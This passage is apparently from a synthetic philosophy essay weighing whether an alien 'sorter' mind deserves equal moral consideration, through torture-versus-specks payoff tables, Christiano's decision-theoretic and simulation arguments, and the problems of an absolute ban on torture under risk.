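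| | Sorter prevents the human's torture | Sorter prevents the specks |
|---|---|---|
| Human prevents the sorter's torture | 5.05 million | 105 million |
| Human prevents the specks | 1.05 million | 101 million |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the sorter does, the human gets a total 4 million lower by preventing the specks rather than the torture, and the same is true for the sorter. If both follow their weights, a human and a sorter each suffer fifty years of torture, and each chooser's total is 101 million, instead of the 5.05 million it would be if both had prevented the torture. Two believers in equal consideration would each prevent the torture, whatever they expected the other to do.

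Similarity weighters who could make a binding agreement would therefore agree to prevent both tortures. Without such an agreement, the human might still reason that the sorter is in the same position and will probably make the same choice. The human loses 4 million units by preventing the sorter's torture, and a human's torture counts for 100 million. Preventing the sorter's torture is therefore worthwhile if the human's choice makes it at least about 4 percentage points more likely that the sorter will prevent a human's torture. Someone who cares only about what their choice causes will reject this reasoning, because nothing the human does can affect the distant planet.

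Christiano offers an argument meant to persuade such people too, though he admits it sounds insane. A civilization that couldn't align its AI might simulate an alien civilization and give the aliens control only if they were kind, judged by whether they would do the same for somebody else. If civilizations do this, we can't be sure that we aren't in such a simulation ourselves, and being kind might get us out. The argument requires that the simulators can tell real kindness from good acting, which Christiano acknowledges.

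In the torture case, both arguments make the sorter's safety depend on facts about others that make no difference to its agony. The first no longer protects the sorter if no alien holds a human captive, because the right-hand column of the table disappears and a similarity weighter should prevent the specks. The second gives no reason to help if nobody is watching, since there is then no test to pass. The first argument also works best between minds that make decisions in similar ways, so it would give little protection to a being that reasoned very differently from us.

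Another commenter asked Christiano whether someone who values aliens directly and also accepts these arguments might count the same intuition twice and end up too nice. He agreed that if decision theory explains why the golden rule appeals to us, its appeal is weaker evidence about what we value. But he doesn't think game theory is the only source of that appeal. He wants to relieve the suffering of people in extreme poverty and animals on factory farms, who have little to offer him, largely because he would want them to help him if their situations were reversed. That reason applies to a captive sorter whether or not anyone can repay the favour.

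### An absolute ban on torture

Some people think torture is wrong whoever the victim is and however many people it would benefit. They would protect the sorter regardless of how much moral weight it has.

The ban would most naturally cover every being that can suffer agony, including the sorter and the maximizer. Since the chooser in the combined case doesn't carry out the torture, the ban must also forbid letting a torture happen in order to spare others minor harms.

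Someone who weights moral concern by similarity could accept such a ban and keep the discount for everything else. The discount would still matter when they had to choose between saving humans and saving sorters from torture. If they gave each sorter a weight of 0.01, they would save one human rather than fifty sorters, while someone who believes in equal consideration would save the fifty.

The main difficulty for the ban is how to treat risk, as it was for Dagher's refusal to take even a minuscule chance of torture. A driver delivering eye drops to people with specks in their eyes might be kidnapped and tortured, so a ban on every risk of torture would forbid the delivery. But a ban only on torture that is certain to happen would not protect the sorter if there were even a 1 per cent chance that the rack would break.

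A cut-off between these extremes also has problems. Suppose the ban applies only when the chance of torture is at least 1 in 1,000. It would then permit ten thousand choices that each have an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a torture. Together, those choices would cause five tortures on average, and the chance of at least one would be over 99 per cent. If we instead apply the cut-off to the whole series, whether one person may take a small risk depends on how many others are taking similar risks.

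Defenders of the ban can reply that it applies to what we intend. A torturer intends the victim's agony, while someone who sends out a driver with eye drops doesn't intend any harm the driver might suffer. This is a good answer for ordinary risks. But the chooser who prevents the specks doesn't intend the sorter's agony either, so a ban on intentional torture doesn't require the chooser to save the sorter.

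A more flexible rule would forbid allowing torture unless doing so prevented enough harm, such as more than a trillion specks. This would protect the sorter when only 5 million people face specks, though not when 3^^^3 do. Carlsmith notes that vast stakes can easily exceed whatever threshold such a rule sets. The rule can handle risk by lowering the threshold in proportion, so that allowing a 1 per cent chance of torture would require preventing more than 10 billion specks. But then we are simply adding up harms, with one torture counting for a trillion specks, and we again have to decide whether a sorter's torture counts for as much as a human's.
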